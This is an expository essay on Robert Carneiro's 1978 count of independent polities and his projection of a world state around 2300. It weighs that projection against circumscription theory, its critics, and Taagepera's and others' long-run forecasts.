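# Robert Carneiro's declining count of independent polities as evidence for an eventual singleton

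## What did Carneiro count, and what did he project?

In 1978 the American anthropologist Robert Carneiro estimated how many politically independent groups had existed on Earth at different dates. He put the number at 600,000 around 1000 BC, most of them single villages. By the 1970s about 150 remained, all of them states. Carneiro extended this decline and projected that the number would reach one, a single world government, around the year 2300. The decline is also cited in a broader argument that intelligent life on Earth will eventually come under one highest-level decision-maker.

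A *polity* is a group of any size that governs itself and answers to no higher political authority. An independent village of a hundred people is one polity, and so was the Roman Empire. A village inside the Roman Empire was not a polity, because it answered to Rome. A *chiefdom* is several villages under the permanent control of one paramount chief, so it counts as one polity.

A *world state* is a single government with authority over all inhabited territory, so the number of polities under it is one. Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, describes it as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organized violence. *Singleton* is a broader term, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom uses for a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency could be a government, an AI or something else. A working world state would therefore be one kind of singleton.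 Carneiro counted polities, so his numbers bear directly on the prospect of a world state, and on that of a singleton only because a world state would be a singleton.

Carneiro (1927–2020) spent his career at the American Museum of Natural History in New York, mostly as a curator of South American ethnology. He was a cultural evolutionist who held that human societies have developed from simple forms to complex ones through regular processes that a science of society can discover. Many of his colleagues disagreed. Graber recounts in *The Concise Evolutionary Essays* that North American cultural anthropology turned after 1970 toward the study of meaning in particular cultures, while Carneiro remained committed to evolutionism. According to Chernela (2025), in *The Making of Knowledge*, Carneiro thought that the highest expression of his work would be mathematical. This may help explain why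 he tried to estimate the number of prehistoric villages in the world, even though they are so hard to count.

### The 1978 figures

The estimates come from Carneiro's chapter *Political Expansion as an Expression of the Principle of Competitive Exclusion* (1978), on pages 205 to 223 of *Origins of the State*, edited by Ronald Cohen and Elman Service. Some reference lists wrongly date the chapter to 1990. Competitive exclusion is the ecological principle that two species competing for exactly the same resources cannot coexist indefinitely. In March 2026 Berghahn published a collection of Carneiro's papers edited by Graber, Carneiro (2026), *The Concise Evolutionary Essays*. The 1978 chapter is the last of its thirteen essays, which Carneiro put in order himself.

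The political scientist Rein Taagepera, who has measured the sizes of states over a span of 5,000 years, reports Carneiro's early figures in *Expansion and Contraction Patterns of Large Polities* (1997). By Carneiro's count, there were fewer than 200,000 political units around 9000 BC. The number grew with the world's population, at least tripling to a peak of 600,000 around 1000 BC. It then fell to about 150 over the next 3,000 years, a decline by a factor of about 4,000.

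In the figures that Taagepera reports, the number of political units rose for most of the last ten thousand years and fell only in the last three thousand. Short accounts of Carneiro tend to omit the increase. The sociologist Christopher Chase-Dunn, for instance, summarizes the estimates as a ten-thousand-year trend toward larger and fewer units.

According to Chase-Dunn (1990), in *World State Formation*, Carneiro made his projection by extending the last two thousand years' trends toward larger and fewer polities. The date of 2300 therefore depends mainly on how many polities existed around the time of the early Roman Empire and how fast they disappeared afterwards. It depends little on the peak and not at all on the figure for 9000 BC.

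Carneiro concluded that a world state would almost certainly form during the next millennium, and would most probably form by about 2300. Taagepera's summary repeats only the year, which makes the forecast look more exact than it was.

Chase-Dunn accepts Carneiro's broad picture as roughly accurate but objects to the smoothness of the curve. Empires grow by conquest and then break up into smaller states or feudal lordships. The largest empires reached new scales in great jumps, with long intervals between them. Chase-Dunn describes the real trend as a staircase with a cycle on top of it. This objection doesn't dispute the direction of the trend, but it does weaken the case for the projected date. Fitting a smooth curve to such a trend can give a rough estimate of the scale polities will reach in the long run, but it can't predict whether the next jump will come in 2300 or a thousand years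 later. Chase-Dunn adds that the forecast holds only if humanity doesn't destroy itself in a nuclear war first.

### Why the number rose before it fell

Two processes drove the number of polities in opposite directions. In the first, which increased it, wandering bands settled into self-governing villages. When a village grew past a certain size, some of its people left and founded another independent village elsewhere, so population growth meant more polities as long as there was empty land to move to. Carneiro had seen the results firsthand during his fieldwork among the Kuikuru of central Brazil, who lived in a single self-governing village of about 145 people.

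The other process was absorption. When one chief gained permanent control of several villages, the count lost those villages and gained one chiefdom. Carneiro cites a chiefdom of about ten villages on the Polynesian island of Futuna, whose formation removed about nine polities from the world total. He also cites Powhatan's chiefdom in Virginia, which the English met in the early 1600s. It took in 163 villages and so replaced up to 163 separate polities. States and empires absorbed chiefdoms in the same way on a larger scale.

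Carneiro dates the first chiefdoms to around 5000 BC, in Mesopotamia. If the number of independent polities peaked around 1000 BC, villages were splitting and being absorbed into larger units for four thousand years before absorption overtook splitting. It took that long because for most of that period chiefdoms and states covered only a few small parts of the Earth's surface, and villages elsewhere went on dividing. The peak is the time when larger units began to absorb villages faster than villages multiplied, rather than a particular event such as the invention of the state. As Carneiro points out, villages went on splitting after the peak, but no longer fast enough to offset absorption.

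This account explains the past decline well, but it also shows how much conditions had changed by the time Carneiro extrapolated to 2300. Taagepera notes that by the early twentieth century, recognized states claimed all dry land outside Antarctica. A village that splits inside a state doesn't add to the number of polities, because both halves are under the same government. Nor can states reduce the number by absorbing free villages, because hardly any are left. Since then, the number could fall only if states merged with or conquered other states, and rise only if states or empires broke up. Most of the decline from 600,000 came from much larger neighbours absorbing villages and small chiefdoms. Extrapolating from the last two thousand years assumes that the number will keep falling at the pace of that earlier process, which has nearly ended.

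### The 2005 version

Carneiro returned to the subject in April 2005, in a public lecture in New York and an interview printed with it. The lecture, *From Autonomous Villages to the State*, gives slightly different numbers.

| | 1978 chapter | 2005 lecture and interview |
|---|---|---|
| Peak number of polities | 600,000, around 1000 BC | about half a million, around 1500 BC |
| Number at the time of writing or speaking | about 150 | 193 |
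| Arrival of a world state | almost certain within the next millennium, most probably by about AD 2300 | "hundreds of years, maybe thousands" |

The change in the peak probably comes from Carneiro recalling his old result in round numbers, not from a revision. He was speaking without notes and introduced the figure with the words "I once estimated". Anyone who quotes the peak should still say which version it comes from, since the two differ by 100,000 polities and five centuries.

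The number of states really did rise between the 1970s and 2005, by more than a quarter. Carneiro did not dwell on this. He told his audience that the number was "now down to 193", which is true of the fall from half a million but misleading given his own earlier figure. Much of the increase came from the dissolution of the last colonial empires and the breakup of the Soviet Union. *Global State Formation*, a paper on the long-run growth of states and cities, treats decolonization and the birth of nation-states out of older empires as developments that have somewhat masked the trend toward larger polities without ending it. That is a reasonable reading of a few decades set against three thousand years, but a few decades of data cannot show whether the trend has been masked or has stopped.

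The biggest change was that Carneiro's forecast had become less definite. He still called the trend toward a world state "irresistible", and mentioned that he had recently written a paper on whether one would come about. Yet when the interviewer asked how long it would take, he began his answer with "If it happens". The low end of his new range, some hundreds of years, still includes 2300, but the high end is well beyond the millennium in which he had earlier thought a world state almost certain. He gave no calculation for the wider range, and compared it only with the two million years of human cultural evolution, next to which even a few thousand years would be quick.

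Carneiro was also undecided about how the last step would happen. In the lecture, he asked whether states would go on conquering one another or would give up their sovereignty for some higher interest, and declined to choose. In the interview, he said that societies never give up their sovereignty voluntarily. Together with the long wait he allowed for, this suggests he was confident that the world would eventually unify politically but much less sure how.

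### How firm are the early figures?

Nobody recorded how many independent villages there were in 1000 BC. Almost all of the units in Carneiro's early totals belonged to peoples without writing, who left no treaties, borders or lists of rulers. An archaeologist who finds the remains of two neighbouring villages can often tell when people lived there and roughly how many. It is much harder to tell whether the villages governed themselves separately or both obeyed a chief in one of them, and so whether to count them as two polities or one.

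Any worldwide total for such a period therefore depends on assumptions about world population, group size or the land each group held. Taagepera's own estimate, for around 3200 BC, shows how much these assumptions matter. He starts from a world population of about 14 million. If each hunting band, family or village controlled about 100 square kilometres, an area about two hours' walk across, the Earth's dry land outside Antarctica would hold 1.3 million such groups, with around ten people in each. If the groups instead had about 100 members and 1,000 square kilometres, there would be a tenth as many. Taagepera thinks the larger groups are implausible and says there may have been as many as a million groups, but he calls the estimate extremely rough.

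The estimate's weak point is the assumed group size. If the same 14 million people had lived in villages of 145, the size of the Kuikuru village, there would have been about 97,000 polities. An independent group at that date could plausibly have had either 10 or 145 people, and the choice between them changes the total by more than a factor of ten. Carneiro's figures for 9000 BC and 1000 BC, on either side of Taagepera's date, fall well within the range from 100,000 to a million, but the range is so wide that this agreement is weak support.

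Later work has not narrowed the range of estimates for the starting number. In *More People and Yet Fewer States*, Taagepera and Nemčok (2024) write that the number of separate tribes and states has shrunk over 5,000 years from "tens of thousands" to a few hundred. Their starting figure is below even the lower limit Taagepera set in 1997. Part of the gap may come from the choice of unit, since one tribe can include many villages, and Carneiro would have counted each village that ran its own affairs.

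Written records cannot always settle how many polities existed. In feudal societies, as Taagepera points out, no single authority had exclusive control over a territory, so a lord might owe obedience to a king for one purpose and rule independently for another. Whether to count such a lord as a polity depends on the definition used, and more archives would not resolve that. Historical atlases also leave large areas blank for early periods. A blank may mean that many small groups lived there, that nobody knows how the people were organized, or that they had no political structure. Taagepera assumes small polities in these areas, possibly no larger than a family, and admits that the assumption is debatable.

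The decline is clear despite this uncertainty. Even if Carneiro's peak was ten times too high, the number of polities still fell from 60,000 to fewer than 200. The speed of the decline is less certain, even over the two thousand years Carneiro used for his projection, because much of the world still lived in small communities that no one was counting when that period began.

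## Why did he expect the number to keep falling?

Carneiro's theory was that polities compete for land much as species compete for food, that larger polities usually win, and that the losers cease to exist as independent units. If so, the number of polities should keep falling as long as competitors remain.

### Competitive exclusion

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1960) summarizes the principle as "complete competitors cannot coexist". He argues that if two species share all their resources, one will be at least slightly better at using them, and its advantage will compound. If it grows 1 percent faster per generation, the ratio of its numbers to its rival's rises about 21,000-fold in a thousand generations. Since the food is limited, the slower-growing species eventually dies out.

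In Carneiro's version, polities take the place of species and land takes the place of food. A polity is excluded when it loses its independence. Its people usually survive, but it is no longer counted. Larger polities have the advantage. Carneiro explains in *The Circumscription Theory* (2012) that a chiefdom could defeat villages that had stayed separate, so the rise of one chiefdom spurred others to form nearby. He called this natural selection. Similar ideas were common among evolutionist anthropologists when he was young. In his introduction to Carneiro's collected essays, Graber quotes a "Law of Cultural Dominance" from 1960, which holds that whichever culture exploits an environment's energy more effectively will spread there at the expense of others. Nothing in Carneiro's reasoning implies that the process would stop before only one polity remained.

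The analogy has two weak points. Species often coexist because they use different resources, as when two birds feed in different parts of the same tree. States can't easily do this, since they all need territory and people to tax, and that seems to favour Carneiro. But the city-states of ancient Greece competed for the same kind of land for centuries without one of them absorbing the rest. Carneiro (2012), in *Answers to Critiques*, attributed this partly to the terrain, which made it easy to unify a small valley and hard to conquer the next one. The result was a series of alliances that kept a precarious balance of power. Unlike species, weaker states form alliances against the strongest one, and they have more reason to as it comes closer to dominating them all.

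The other weak point is that conquest, unlike extinction, can be reversed. Competitive exclusion explains why polities absorb one another, but not why the mergers would last. A conquered village still has its people, its fields and often its own chief. Carneiro himself described the case of Coosa, a large chiefdom in what is now Georgia. Its paramount chief had left the defeated chiefs in office, and by the time a Spanish expedition arrived in 1560, one of them had stopped paying tribute and broken away. Powhatan avoided this in Virginia by replacing local chiefs with his own brothers and sons. Larger states also break up. *Evolution of Complex Hierarchical Societies* (Turchin and Gavrilets, 2009) cites figures showing that after the Carolingian empire collapsed, France contained at least 29 independent polities by the end of the ninth century and 55 a hundred years later.

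### From village to state in coastal Peru

Carneiro explained how polities began absorbing one another with his circumscription theory, which made him famous. *Circumscription* is his term for natural or social barriers that keep defeated groups from moving away. In *A Theory of the Origin of the State*, Carneiro (1970) found signs of war wherever early states had formed, but people had also fought constantly in places where no state ever formed. War alone could not explain the difference, so he compared the Amazon basin, which had no states, with the coast of Peru, which produced an empire.

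Both regions began with small independent farming villages that grew and split. Amazonia had plenty of spare forest. Even in the relatively crowded Upper Xingu, where Carneiro did his fieldwork, villages were at least 10 or 15 miles apart. Amazonian villages fought for revenge, women and prestige rather than land. The losers often moved to another stretch of forest, where they could farm about as well as before. War therefore spread villages out and kept them independent.

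On the Peruvian coast, farmers lived in about 78 short, narrow valleys, with mountains behind them, the sea in front and desert on both sides. Villages split and spread until no good land was left in any valley. Farmers then built terraces and irrigation, but new fields didn't keep pace with the population, and villages began to fight over land. A village that lost had nowhere to go. The victors killed its people, expelled them, or let them stay in return for submission, which meant paying tribute and sometimes also coming under the victors' government.

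Repeated wars of this kind produced chiefdoms. The chiefdoms then fought each other until the strongest ruled a whole valley, with a government centralized enough to count as a state. Strong valleys conquered weak ones until the Incas ruled all of Peru. At each stage the political units grew larger and fewer. Carneiro admitted he had inferred this sequence, though he thought it fitted the archaeology.

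He added that people can be barriers too. Along the Amazon River, fish and fertile floodplain soil drew dense populations, so a defeated village that tried to move away found other villages in its path. Carneiro credited this *social circumscription* with the large chiefdoms that arose along the river. It works more slowly than deserts and mountains because some groups slip out between their neighbours.

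Social circumscription is the part of the theory most relevant to the future. States now claim almost all habitable land, so a defeated population has nowhere empty to settle. Chernela suggests that if population densities continue to rise, circumscription by social and political divisions may become the rule. The conditions that Carneiro saw in a Peruvian valley would then extend to the whole planet.

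Carneiro later changed his mind about the first step, from separate villages to a chiefdom. In his 1970 account, the strongest village conquered its neighbours one at a time. By 2012 he thought it more likely that allied villages chose a temporary war leader, who normally gave up his powers when the fighting ended. As wars became more frequent, the leader had fewer occasions to step down, and loyal warriors helped him keep control in peacetime. The alliance became a chiefdom without any one village conquering the others. Carneiro called this view tentative.

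### Were the valleys really crowded?

In 2012 the journal *Social Evolution & History* published a symposium with 22 sets of comments on the theory, many of which challenged its starting point, population growth. In *The Formation of Political Hierarchies and the Loss of Autonomy*, Marcus (2012) accepts that war helped to create states but proposes "competitive interaction" as the cause of the wars. Her main case is the Valley of Oaxaca in Mexico, where three chiefdoms competed. Around 500 BC the leaders of one moved 2,000 followers to a mountaintop, Monte Albán, and began a defensive wall three kilometres long. Their forces attacked the rival centre of Tilcajete in 330 BC, but Tilcajete doubled in size and held out until a second attack three centuries later. The struggle produced a unified Zapotec state. Marcus and her colleagues have found many such rivalries that led to war before population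 growth seems to have played a part.

Carneiro first replied that crowding can be hard to see. Farmers who clear forest plots normally leave each one fallow for about 20 years. If they start returning after 12 or 15, they are already short of land, although a visitor would see mostly trees. In Egypt, empty stretches along the Nile might have been buffer zones between warring districts whose own settlements were packed. He then conceded that wars of conquest can begin before there is any population pressure. He thought the theory still held, because war still united villages, and crowding, where it existed, would only intensify the wars.

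Peregrine (2012), in *Population Pressure Problems*, asks how anyone could test whether population pressure caused a war if the pressure is so hard to detect. He also points to evidence that population fell shortly before states arose in Oaxaca and lower Mesopotamia. For Oaxaca, Carneiro answered with newer figures showing that Monte Albán's population tripled to more than 17,000 between 300 and 100 BC. He suggested that the city's wars had killed enough people elsewhere to lower the regional total. That may explain the decline, but the winning city's growth during the wars can't show that land shortage started them.

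Other critics reject circumscription completely. Stocker and Xiao (2019) point out in *Early State Formation* that people walked into the Basin of Mexico over the same mountains that supposedly hemmed them in, and that Aztec armies later crossed them and marched as far as Guatemala. Stocker himself has made the crossing on foot, during a three-day pilgrimage. They argue that early states formed near river mouths because fish and other wild food could support large populations there. Carneiro had already conceded in 2012 that natural barriers speed up state formation but aren't essential to it. His original argument also partly answers these critics, because it concerned where people could farm. Unlike an army, which can return home, a defeated village that flees across a desert has to find farmland on the other side.

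The Asian steppe is harder for Carneiro to explain, because nomads built huge empires there on open grassland with no barriers and no concentrated resources. When the anthropologist David Sneath raised this, Carneiro admitted that he had avoided central Asia largely for that reason. He could say in his defense only that the nomads had certainly made war.

### Did villages fight to conquer?

Carneiro's original account depended on villages subjugating the neighbours they defeated. Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev (2016), in *Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State*, used cross-cultural databases to check how often this happened. They sorted 166 societies by the number of levels of government above the local community: none for independent communities, one for simple chiefdoms, two for complex chiefdoms, and generally more for states. They then looked at what each society fought for.

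| Levels of government above the community | Societies | Fought to subjugate people or territory | Fought for land to use | Fought for plunder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 1% | 18% | 58% |
| 1 | 43 | 12% | 44% | 72% |
| 2 | 22 | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 18 | 61% | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 11 | 82% | 27% | 27% |

Only one of the 72 independent communities fought to subjugate others. Zinkina and colleagues conclude that conquest is more a result of chiefdoms and states than a cause of them. They also cite the New Guinea Highlands, where farmers lived on crowded land surrounded by neighbours for thousands of years and fought often, yet formed no chiefdoms.

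The figures are a snapshot, which limits what they can show about causes. A village that conquered its neighbours would appear in the table as a chiefdom, so few of the remaining villages would be conquerors even if conquest had created every chiefdom. Still, the near-total absence of conquest among villages is strong evidence against Carneiro's 1970 account of the first step, but not against his war-leader account, which doesn't need villages to conquer each other. Zinkina and colleagues welcome that version but point out that it would work equally well without circumscription.

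The bottom of the table matters more for the forecast than the top, and it shows that most societies with three or more levels of government did fight to subjugate others. Even if Carneiro was wrong about how villages became chiefdoms, he may have been right that states, once they existed, absorbed their neighbours by force.

### Could polities unite without war?

Barry (2012), in *Political Integration without Warfare*, agrees that larger governments most often formed through conquest or the threat of it, but argues that communities can also unite by consent. This is easier when they share a language, beliefs and recent ancestors, intermarry, and have enough resources for everyone. His examples include the Iroquois League, which united five tribes in what is now New York State for centuries, the United Nations, and the European Common Market.

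Carneiro answered that the United Nations, founded in 1945, has little bearing on how the first chiefdoms arose, and asked how many wars it had averted. A simpler reason Barry's modern examples don't settle the matter is that neither the United Nations nor the European Union has reduced the number of polities. Members of the United Nations still govern themselves, and members of the European Union can leave, as Britain did in 2020.

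Caral challenges the theory more directly. It was the centre of a chiefdom on the coast of Peru some four thousand years ago, in the region that supplied Carneiro's model case, and the archaeologist Jonathan Haas found no trace of warfare there. Carneiro granted that a single genuine exception would damage a theory meant to be universal, but he was not convinced that Caral was one. He suggested that evidence of warfare might lie under the sand, or that the inhabitants might have removed their fortifications once the valley was united.

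### What if population stops growing?

Carneiro's projection treats unification as a function of time. In 2004 Graber proposed population pressure as the alternative. If population pressure drives unification, time matters only because population has usually grown over time.

Graber had already put crowding into a formula. As Chernela describes it, he multiplied the rate of population growth by circumscription, the degree to which something prevents people from spreading into new territory. If a population grows by 2 percent a year, the crowding rate is 1 percent when new land takes up half of the growth and 2 percent when there is no new land. Graber tested the model on the westward expansion of the North American colonies and the United States between 1625 and 1900, and found the link between circumscription and war that he expected.

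The formula also implies that without population growth, the crowding rate is zero however little free land remains. Many demographers expect world population to peak within this century, about two hundred years before Carneiro's date of 2300. People could still fight over resources after growth stopped, especially if water or farmland became scarcer, but the steady increase in density that Graber regards as the cause of political growth would have ended. Carneiro's concession to Marcus partly answers this problem, since conquest that can start without crowding could also continue without it. But he would lose his reason for expecting the pressure to keep building.

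The twentieth century was a rough test of Carneiro's theory. Graber (2015), in *Is Political Evolution Over?*, notes that it brought more population pressure and a great deal of war, yet the average population of nations rose only modestly, much less than the theory predicts. He offers two explanations. Pressure and war may be necessary but not sufficient for polities to grow, and any further growth will again come by force. Alternatively, growth may have taken a new form, voluntary federation, as nations afraid of another world war gave up a little autonomy to the League of Nations and then to the United Nations. To support the second explanation, he reports a regression in which population density accounts for about 75 percent of the variation in voluntary federation. But many other things also changed steadily over the century, and their effects can hardly be separated from density's with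 only eleven data points, one per decade.

### Competition needs a competitor

Peter Turchin, a historian of long-run social change, and Sergey Gavrilets, a mathematical biologist, agree with Carneiro that war made societies larger, but they expect a different ending. In their theory, war favors larger groups and groups whose members cooperate well. Since nobody can keep track of relationships with more than a few hundred people, societies grew by adding levels of command, with villages under a chief, chiefs under a higher chief, and so on.

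Turchin and Gavrilets built a simulation to test whether the idea is coherent. Villages occupy a grid of hexagons. Each year the leading village of a polity decides whether to attack its weakest neighbour, and conquered villages pay tribute to the village above them. Subordinates rebel when they calculate that they can win. With little warfare, polities of two or three levels form and collapse, and none holds more than a tiny part of the map. With intense warfare, polities reach six levels or more and occasionally conquer large parts of the map, but these also break up.

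War tends to be fiercest between peoples who differ most in culture, so they expected the largest states to form where such peoples met. History gives this some support. Of 65 empires that exceeded a million square kilometres before 1800, over 90 percent lay in or beside the dry belt from the Sahara to the Gobi, where farmers faced nomadic herders. This fits poorly with the analogy to competitive exclusion, because herders and farmers live off the land in different ways and should have competed less than two farming peoples would. It suggests that dangerous neighbours with a different culture did more to enlarge states than competition for the same resources.

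A world state would have no such neighbour. Turchin and Gavrilets therefore think a stable one is unlikely unless people find a new basis for large-scale cooperation, and that if one did arise it would quickly split. They cite the European Union as a small example, because its members had trouble agreeing on a response to the 2008 financial crisis after the Soviet threat had gone. The example is somewhat weaker now, since the union survived that crisis and its members again face a common threat from Russia. The argument is about whether a world state would last. It doesn't rule out one power defeating its final rival, because that power would have an enemy until then.

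### From a few great powers to one

Carneiro's mechanism requires a winner that can force the loser to submit without suffering ruinous losses. Nuclear weapons undermine this condition. A nuclear-armed state that is losing a conventional war can still destroy the attacker's cities, so conquering it is no longer worthwhile. Threats against it are less effective for the same reason. Carneiro describes how the Incas tried persuasion before force, and how small neighbours submitted when an Inca army was at the border. Those neighbours could not destroy Cuzco in return. Deterrence could fail, or a new technology, perhaps AI, could let one state disarm the rest, but neither possibility follows from the decline in the number of polities since the time of independent villages.

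Most states have no nuclear weapons, and for them the change is in the law and in how other states react to conquest. The United Nations Charter of 1945 forbids the use of force against a state's territorial integrity. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition restored its independence within seven months. Conquest hasn't ended, since Russia annexed parts of Ukraine in 2014 and 2022. The political scientist Dan Altman compiled attempts at conquest since 1945 and found that attempts to take whole states had become rare, while seizures of small territories remained much more common than earlier research had recognized. These small seizures move borders without changing the number of states.

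If force can't finish the process, agreement would have to. States have a motive to agree because, as *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008) points out, no single government can fix problems that endanger most of the world's population. But Carneiro held that no independent unit, from hamlet to empire, ever gives up its sovereignty voluntarily. He used this rule against every theory in which villages formed states for their mutual benefit, and it counts equally against great powers forming a world state. Because nuclear deterrence also stops the strongest states from conquering each other, his own theory implies that they won't unite, contrary to his forecast.

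The rule is probably too strict. East Germany joined West Germany by treaty in 1990, without a war, which reduced the number of states by one. The two shared a language and a long history, much like the communities Barry thinks are most likely to unite peacefully, whereas the United States, China and Russia have no such ties.

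## Do other measurements and projections agree?

Carneiro's figures are hard to reconcile with his projected date of 2300. If the number of polities had fallen by the same percentage every year, from 600,000 in 1000 BC to 150 in 1978, it would have halved about every 250 years. (This is our calculation, not Carneiro's.) Going from 150 to one takes a little over seven more halvings, so at that rate the world would reach a single polity around 3780. To get there by 2300, the number would have to halve about every 45 years, more than five times as fast. The figures in Carneiro's 2005 lecture, half a million in 1500 BC and 193 in 2005, give an even later date, around 4350.

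However many ancient villages there were, the number of polities would have to fall much faster than its long-run average rate to reach one by Carneiro's date of 2300. If his peak was ten times too high, the decline has been slower, and at a constant percentage rate it would reach one around 4470. A higher peak would bring the date forward, but even if each of the roughly 50 million people alive in 1000 BC had been a separate polity, the number would reach one only around 3150.

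A constant rate is only an assumption. Taagepera uses it in his own projections because it is the simplest one and he knows of no theoretical reason for the rate to rise or fall over time.

### Weighting polities by size

A count of polities gives Tuvalu, a Pacific state of about 10,000 people, the same weight as China. The count would fall by one if Tuvalu joined Fiji, the same as if China and India merged and put more than a third of humanity under one government.

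Taagepera therefore uses an *effective number* of polities, a measure that political scientists also use to compare party systems. The formula is

N = A² / ΣAᵢ²

where A is the total amount of land and Aᵢ is the land held by each polity. Squaring gives large polities more weight. In a world of four polities with 45, 29, 21 and 5 percent of the land, the total squared is 10,000 and the squares of the four shares add up to 3,332, so N is 3.0. By this measure, the land is as concentrated as it would be among three equal polities. If each of the four held 25 percent, N would be exactly four. N also has a meaning in terms of chance: if someone picks two points on land at random, the probability that both lie in the same polity is 1/N.

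N can be estimated for early history, when nobody recorded the small polities, because it depends mostly on the largest ones. If one polity holds 53 percent of the land, another holds 17 percent, and no other holds more than 15 percent, N must lie between about 2.8 and 3.2. But very different distributions of land can give the same N. Three polities of equal size give an N of 3, and so can a world in which one polity holds more than half the land and six smaller ones share the rest. N is also no help for the time before the first states, when there were no large polities to measure.

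### Taagepera's two curves

Taagepera measured territory from historical atlases, treating each coloured patch on a map as a polity. He estimated populations by combining these territories with published regional population figures. He then fitted an exponential curve to each series, with t as the year AD.

| | By area | By population |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted curve | 1300e^(–0.0019t) | 31e^(–0.0008t) |
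| r² | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| Time to halve | about 365 years | about 870 years |
| Year the curve reaches one | about 3800 | about 4300 |
| Curve's value for 1995 | 29 | 6 |
| Actual value in 1995 | 24 | 15 |

r² is the share of the variation that the curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The halving times and the curves' values for 1995 follow from the equations.

A world state would be a single polity whether measured by area or population, so the two curves ought to reach one in the same year. Taagepera reasoned that large polities tend to form where people are, so population should be at least as concentrated as land. The population-based number should therefore lie between one and the area-based number. Lacking further information, he took the geometric mean of these limits, which is the square root of the area-based number. Curves that follow this rule exactly and lie close to the fitted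 ones both reach one in 3982.

The rule fits the long-run averages fairly well, but it fit badly by the end of the period. The square root of 24 is about 5, while the actual population-based number in 1995 was 15. The combined date therefore assumes that a relationship that had largely stopped holding will hold again.

The year 3982 is also far more precise than the data allow, and Taagepera warned that "extrapolation is not prediction". The area-based values stray from the curve by as much as a factor of ten. The lower edge of that range reaches one around 2600, which Taagepera took to mean that even a short-lived world state was highly unlikely before then. By the same reasoning, two blocs of equal size could briefly divide the world as early as 2200, but the chance of that would not reach 50 percent until around 3400.

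The area curve gives a date of about 3800, close to the 3780 from Carneiro's figures. The match is partly luck, because the plain count has fallen faster than the effective number but also has further to fall.

An r² of 0.90 does not show that the curve will hold in future. Many smooth curves would account for most of the variation in a series that falls from about a million to a few dozen, and this series fell in steps. The area-based number never dropped below 8,000 before 650 BC, even when empires were at their largest, and never rose above 1,300 after 500 BC, even when they collapsed. Taagepera credits this change to better ways of governing at a distance. The Persian kings sped up messages with relay stations and gave provincial governors real power without letting them become independent princes. An earlier step came with the first states around 3000 BC, and a less distinct one came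 after 1600 with the compass and later the telegraph.

Taagepera and Nemčok (2024), in *More People, Fewer States*, call the three phases runner, rider and engineer empires, after the way messages travelled. If faster messages caused the steps, it isn't clear what would cause another, since a message can already cross the world in under a second. New methods of administration might cause one, but we can't predict that from a curve fitted to the earlier steps.

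The same book updates the projections. Its chapter *How the Number of States Has Decreased, and What Is Ahead* projects a single world state around 3700 based on area and 5000 based on population. Another chapter, *How Top States Have Become Larger*, extrapolates the largest state's share of the world and gets 4400 based on area and 5300 based on population. The four estimates average about 4600. Taagepera and Nemčok are more confident about the near term, and call a world state "highly unlikely much ahead of 3000". Between 1997 and 2024, the population-based date moved 700 years later and the area-based date moved 100 years earlier, which gives some idea of how much the dates can change when the projection is repeated.

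### Why the forecasts differ

Other scholars have made similar projections from different data. The anthropologist Raoul Naroll studied historical empires and in 1967 put the chance of a world state by 2200 at 50 percent. In 1973 Marano projected the growth of the largest empire forward until it covered all the land. In *Predicting the Future State of the World Using Archaeological Data*, Peregrine, Ember and Ember (2004) scored 289 archaeological cases from the past 12,000 years for political integration, roughly how far government extended beyond the local community. They found that integration had risen along a quadratic curve that steepened with time.

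| Forecast | What it extrapolates | World state |
|---|---|---|
| Naroll, 1967 | Sizes of historical empires | 50 percent chance by 2200 |
| Marano, 1973 | Area of the largest empire | About 3500 |
| Carneiro, 1978 | Plain number of polities | Most probably by about 2300 |
| Taagepera, 1997 | Effective number of polities | About 4000 |
| Peregrine and colleagues, 2004 | Political integration | Likely by 5000 |
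| Taagepera and Nemčok, 2024 | Effective number and largest state's share | About 4600 |

Naroll's early date rests partly on the assumption that there would always be at least one state as large as the Soviet Union. He saw no reason to expect the Soviet Union to break up, but it did 24 years later, and Russia, its largest successor, is about a quarter smaller. Taagepera points out that someone could have said the same of the British Empire seventy years before Naroll. Assuming that the largest state will never be smaller than the current record makes the predicted date of a world state too early.

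Marano's date depends on the shape of the curve. He assumed exponential growth, which continues at the same percentage rate until the land runs out. Taagepera had earlier fitted the sizes of the largest polities with a logistic curve, which flattens as it approaches the total, so slowly that he expected no stable, almost worldwide empire within the next thousand years. The historical record is of little help in choosing between the two curves, because they differ most when one polity holds most of the land, and the largest empire so far, the British, held about 26 percent.

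The forecast by Peregrine and colleagues is harder to compare with the rest. "Likely by 5000" gives a latest date, so it is consistent with a world state forming much sooner. They also measured integration rather than the number of polities. A rise in integration means that governments have come to rule through more levels or over more communities, but many such governments can exist side by side, as they do today. They acknowledge possible problems with the method, and in the subtitle they call the study an exercise in "archaeomancy", or divination by archaeology.

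These forecasts all extrapolate overlapping parts of a single history, and two of them share an author and a method, so the later dates do not independently confirm one another. Compared with the other forecasts, Carneiro's date is unusually early, and the only earlier one relied on the Soviet Union staying intact.

### Has the decline stopped?

The area-based number reached its lowest point, 9, in 1925, when the British Empire was at its largest. By 1990 it had risen to 19. The breakup of the Soviet Union raised it to 24 by 1995, meaning that the world's land was less than half as concentrated as in 1925.

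The figure of 24 is still slightly below the 29 that the long-run curve gives for 1995. On this measure, the end of the colonial empires brought the world back from an unusual low to about where the trend would put it, rather than reversing the trend. Taagepera also doubted that fragmentation could go much further. He calculated that the number would stay below 30 even if Russia lost all its non-Russian republics, Quebec left Canada, Tibet became independent, and Kashmir and the Sikh region left India. To return to the fragmentation of 1500, the United States, Australia, Brazil and the core areas of Canada, Russia and China would all have to break into several pieces. Six of the fifteen largest polities in history exist now, which is at least as much evidence that large states can coexist as that they will merge.

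The population figures are worse for Carneiro. The effective number by population fell to about 5 around AD 100 and has shown no lasting decline since. It returned to about 5 after 1800 and then rose to 15 by 1995, more than twice what the fitted curve gives. Almost all of the decline that the curve extends to the year 4300 therefore happened in the first three thousand years. A world state would have to govern the world's people, not just its land, so the lack of any lasting decline over nineteen centuries is a serious objection to treating the trend as steady.

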